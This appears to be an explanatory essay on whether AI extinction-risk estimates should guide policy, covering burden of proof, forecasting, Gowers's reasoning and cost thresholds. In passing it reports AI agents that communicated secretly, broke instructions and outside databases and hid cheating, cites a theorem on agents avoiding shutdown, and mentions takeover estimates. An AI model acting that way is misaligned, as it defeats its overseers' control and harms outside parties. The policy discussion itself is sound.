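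In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions. They add that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if people ever used them to argue for restrictions.

They base this on the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a government most needs to justify a policy when it is costly and the costs fall unevenly, as with a ban on open releases, which would mainly hurt the companies and researchers who rely on open models.

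A burden of proof is a rule about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. A court that acquits a defendant for lack of proof has not found him innocent. Similarly, campaigners' failure to justify restrictions would not show that the risk is low.

A reader who commented on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk. They have a partial defence, because it is possible to know whether something raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A doctor can be sure that smoking makes a patient's lung cancer more likely without being able to say how likely it is, but the doctor has decades of data. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence seems to come largely from a wider judgment of their own, set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI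 as Normal Technology*, that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet and not to a separate, superintelligent species.

A government that leaves companies free to build superintelligence is also making a choice, because it allows them to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. Véliz compares AI executives to the bankers of 2008, because the people who carry most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions. The liberal principle could then count against the companies, since the belief that their systems will be safe is also one that reasonable people reject. With medicines, the manufacturer has to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug.

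Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a drug company can run a trial, whereas no AI company can prove that its systems will never kill everyone, so putting the burden of proof on AI companies would amount to a ban. That seems right, but campaigners can't prove that the systems will kill everyone either. Whichever side has to prove its case will lose, so choosing who bears the burden nearly decides the matter. That choice depends on how we weigh freedom against safety, and a better p(doom) estimate would not settle it.

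### Should governments use the numbers at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to leave these estimates out of policy. They address the 2026 preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* mainly to the people who receive the numbers, because they doubt they could persuade safety advocates to stop using the estimates. They think forecasters should explain their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that only ask many researchers for a number and publish the average.

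They also warn against a modern form of Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God if there is any chance that he exists, because the possible reward is infinite. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived. Suppose, for illustration, that this is 10 million billion people. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is then as bad as 10 million certain deaths, and preventing it takes priority over almost everything else. People who reason this way have little need for an accurate estimate, because even if the true risk is a hundred times smaller, the expected loss is still 100,000 lives.

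If extinction is infinitely bad, comparing expected losses can't show whether AI should be restricted. Restricting AI has at least a tiny chance of preventing a discovery that would save humanity from some other disaster, so the expected loss is infinite with or without the restriction.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the worry to much larger probabilities and finite losses. They say that a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures, perhaps even stopping AI development, but that changing the world on so little evidence would be unwise. Acting on a 1% risk is not Pascal's wager, though, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The objection here is only that nobody can show the 1% is right, which they had already argued.

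Forecasters reply that a stated probability is at least open to challenge. A product manager at Metaculus, the forecasting website, made this case in response to the 2024 essay. People understand words such as "negligible" very differently, whereas numbers can show exactly where two people disagree. In the product manager's example, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening and would go up to one in a thousand if it did. The worried person thinks it has an 80% chance and would go up only to 10.2%.

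The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

to the sceptic's present risk, so that risk should already be at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. This supports the argument better than its author intended. If the sceptic had said "very unlikely" and "somewhat more likely", nobody could have found the mistake. But a person's numbers can be perfectly consistent and still all be wrong.

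The product manager also says that Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets published articles saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. A government could have used those forecasts, even though the war was in some ways unprecedented. But forecasters could watch troop movements, and they learned the outcome within three months.

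Even an accurate p(doom) might be the wrong number for choosing a policy. Another reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that a mission would divert it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be absurd. Similarly, a commenter on Hanania's essay noted that nobody can use a forecaster's low estimate to argue against regulation if the forecaster already assumed that governments would regulate AI.

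To judge a policy, a government needs two estimates of the risk, one with the policy and one without it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, comes closer to this than most. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. But the introduction to his lectures describes the risk remaining after realistic policy responses only as "exceptionally high", so readers can't tell from it how much he expects those policies to reduce the risk. Lohn's measures of belief and plausibility would help with a different problem, by showing how much evidence supports each estimate.

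### Gowers tries to judge the arguments himself

An outsider who doesn't trust anyone's estimate can look at the arguments instead. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes trying to do this. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman, who had won a Fields Medal that summer, announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety and invited Gowers to advise a new institute. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

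He admits that part of him had been "actively resisting" the subject. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He compares his resistance to his refusal, years earlier, to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because people had told him that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

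Gowers gives a rare first-hand account of a motive for not worrying about AI that is unrelated to money. His account can't show how common the motive is, but it shows how it might work. He describes avoiding the evidence rather than twisting it, so his low level of worry felt to him like having no strong opinion.

He sorts the arguments into layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to people when they first hear about the risk, and each layer above contains replies to the one below. When he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main objection was that AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. He now thinks he offered little more than bottom-layer arguments. One reply to his objection is Turner's theorem, in which agents avoid shutdown without valuing survival. A sceptic can answer that training may prevent this in real systems.

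Anyone can use this method without trusting anybody's p(doom). A reader who finds that her favourite objection has a well-known reply has learned something, whoever wrote the reply. But the method is slow, and it can't settle questions that depend on evidence nobody has. Gowers also isn't a neutral judge. He joined the institute's panel before he began to study the question seriously, and he read Yudkowsky and Soares's book before writing the essay. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

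### Which policies depend on the number

An exact p(doom) matters only if it would change what we do. As a rough rule, a policy is worth its cost if

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk the policy removes × size of the loss > cost of the policy

A policy that costs a ten-thousandth as much as the catastrophe would and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A policy that costs a hundredth as much as the catastrophe and removes half of the risk is worthwhile above 2%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the probability at 0.38% and so should support only the first policy. The median AI expert put it at 3% and should support both, and would still do so at 10%.

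A commenter on Hanania's essay thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. This is true of any policy whose threshold, the risk at which it becomes justified, is below 2% or above 17%. But a policy with a threshold of 5% would be justified at 17% and not at 2%, and drastic policies could easily have thresholds between those two estimates.

The share of the risk that a policy removes is often harder to estimate than the risk itself. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He evidently means 0.1 percentage points, which gives the same result whether the total risk is 1% or 50%. If mathematicians could remove only a thousandth of the existing risk, they would save about 820,000 expected lives at a total risk of 10%, and about 31,000 at 0.38%. Nobody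 has measured how much mathematicians could reduce the risk, so the 0.1% figure is also a matter of judgment.

The table sorts some common proposals by how much they depend on the risk estimate. Turner wants independent auditors, mandatory incident reporting, monitoring of large computing facilities, licences for major training runs, and a slowdown of the largest ones. Christiano proposes measures ranging from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination, and he thinks we should probably slow down now.

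| Policy | Reasons to do it even if the risk of extinction is negligible | Dependence on p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for pandemics, strengthening cyber defences | Natural diseases and ordinary hackers | Very low |
| Independent audits, mandatory incident reports | AI agents have already broken into companies | Low, if the rules are cheap to follow |
| Monitoring large computing facilities, so that a slowdown is possible later | Some help against misuse | Moderate |
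| Licensing major training runs, limiting open releases | Less misuse, but at a cost to competition and research | High |
| Slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development | More time to adapt, but delayed benefits | Very high |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In their follow-up essay, they agree with the safety community that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes. They cite a 2019 report, written before COVID-19, which warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries $1–2 per person per year. At $2 per person, the world would spend about $15 billion a year, compared with a loss of over $4 trillion from the pandemic. Preparation that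 fully prevented such a pandemic would pay for itself if one were due about every 300 years, even without counting the value of the lives saved.

The facts about AI agents that support the case for audits and incident reports are also widely accepted. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is hostile to p(doom) and finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. But it accepts that the agents in the Hugging Face case communicated secretly, violated instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up cheating. It predicts that the necessary measures will be less sweeping than either people alarmed about AI or their critics suggest.

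Even policies that make sense at any level of risk take attention and staff away from other problems. Harford points out that AI companies' predictions draw attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and that the most dangerous risks may be the ones we have stopped watching. A government has a limited number of officials, and those who write rules for AI audits can't also plan for the next pandemic.

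The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways had another objection, that policies should also help if the risk is high. Sandbags are a sensible precaution for a house near a river whether the chance of a flood is 1% or 50%, but at 50% the family should probably move. Similarly, audits and better cyber defences are easy to justify across the whole range of estimates, but they may be far too little if Christiano is right.

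People who disagree about p(doom) will often also disagree about whether to slow or stop the most advanced AI development. Supporters of a pause can point out that governments could lift it if it proved unnecessary, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction. But a pause can also do permanent harm, since patients may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and a less careful country may take the lead. To weigh these risks, a government would need to know roughly how likely a catastrophe is and how much a pause would reduce that likelihood, and for now both estimates would have to come from someone's judgment.
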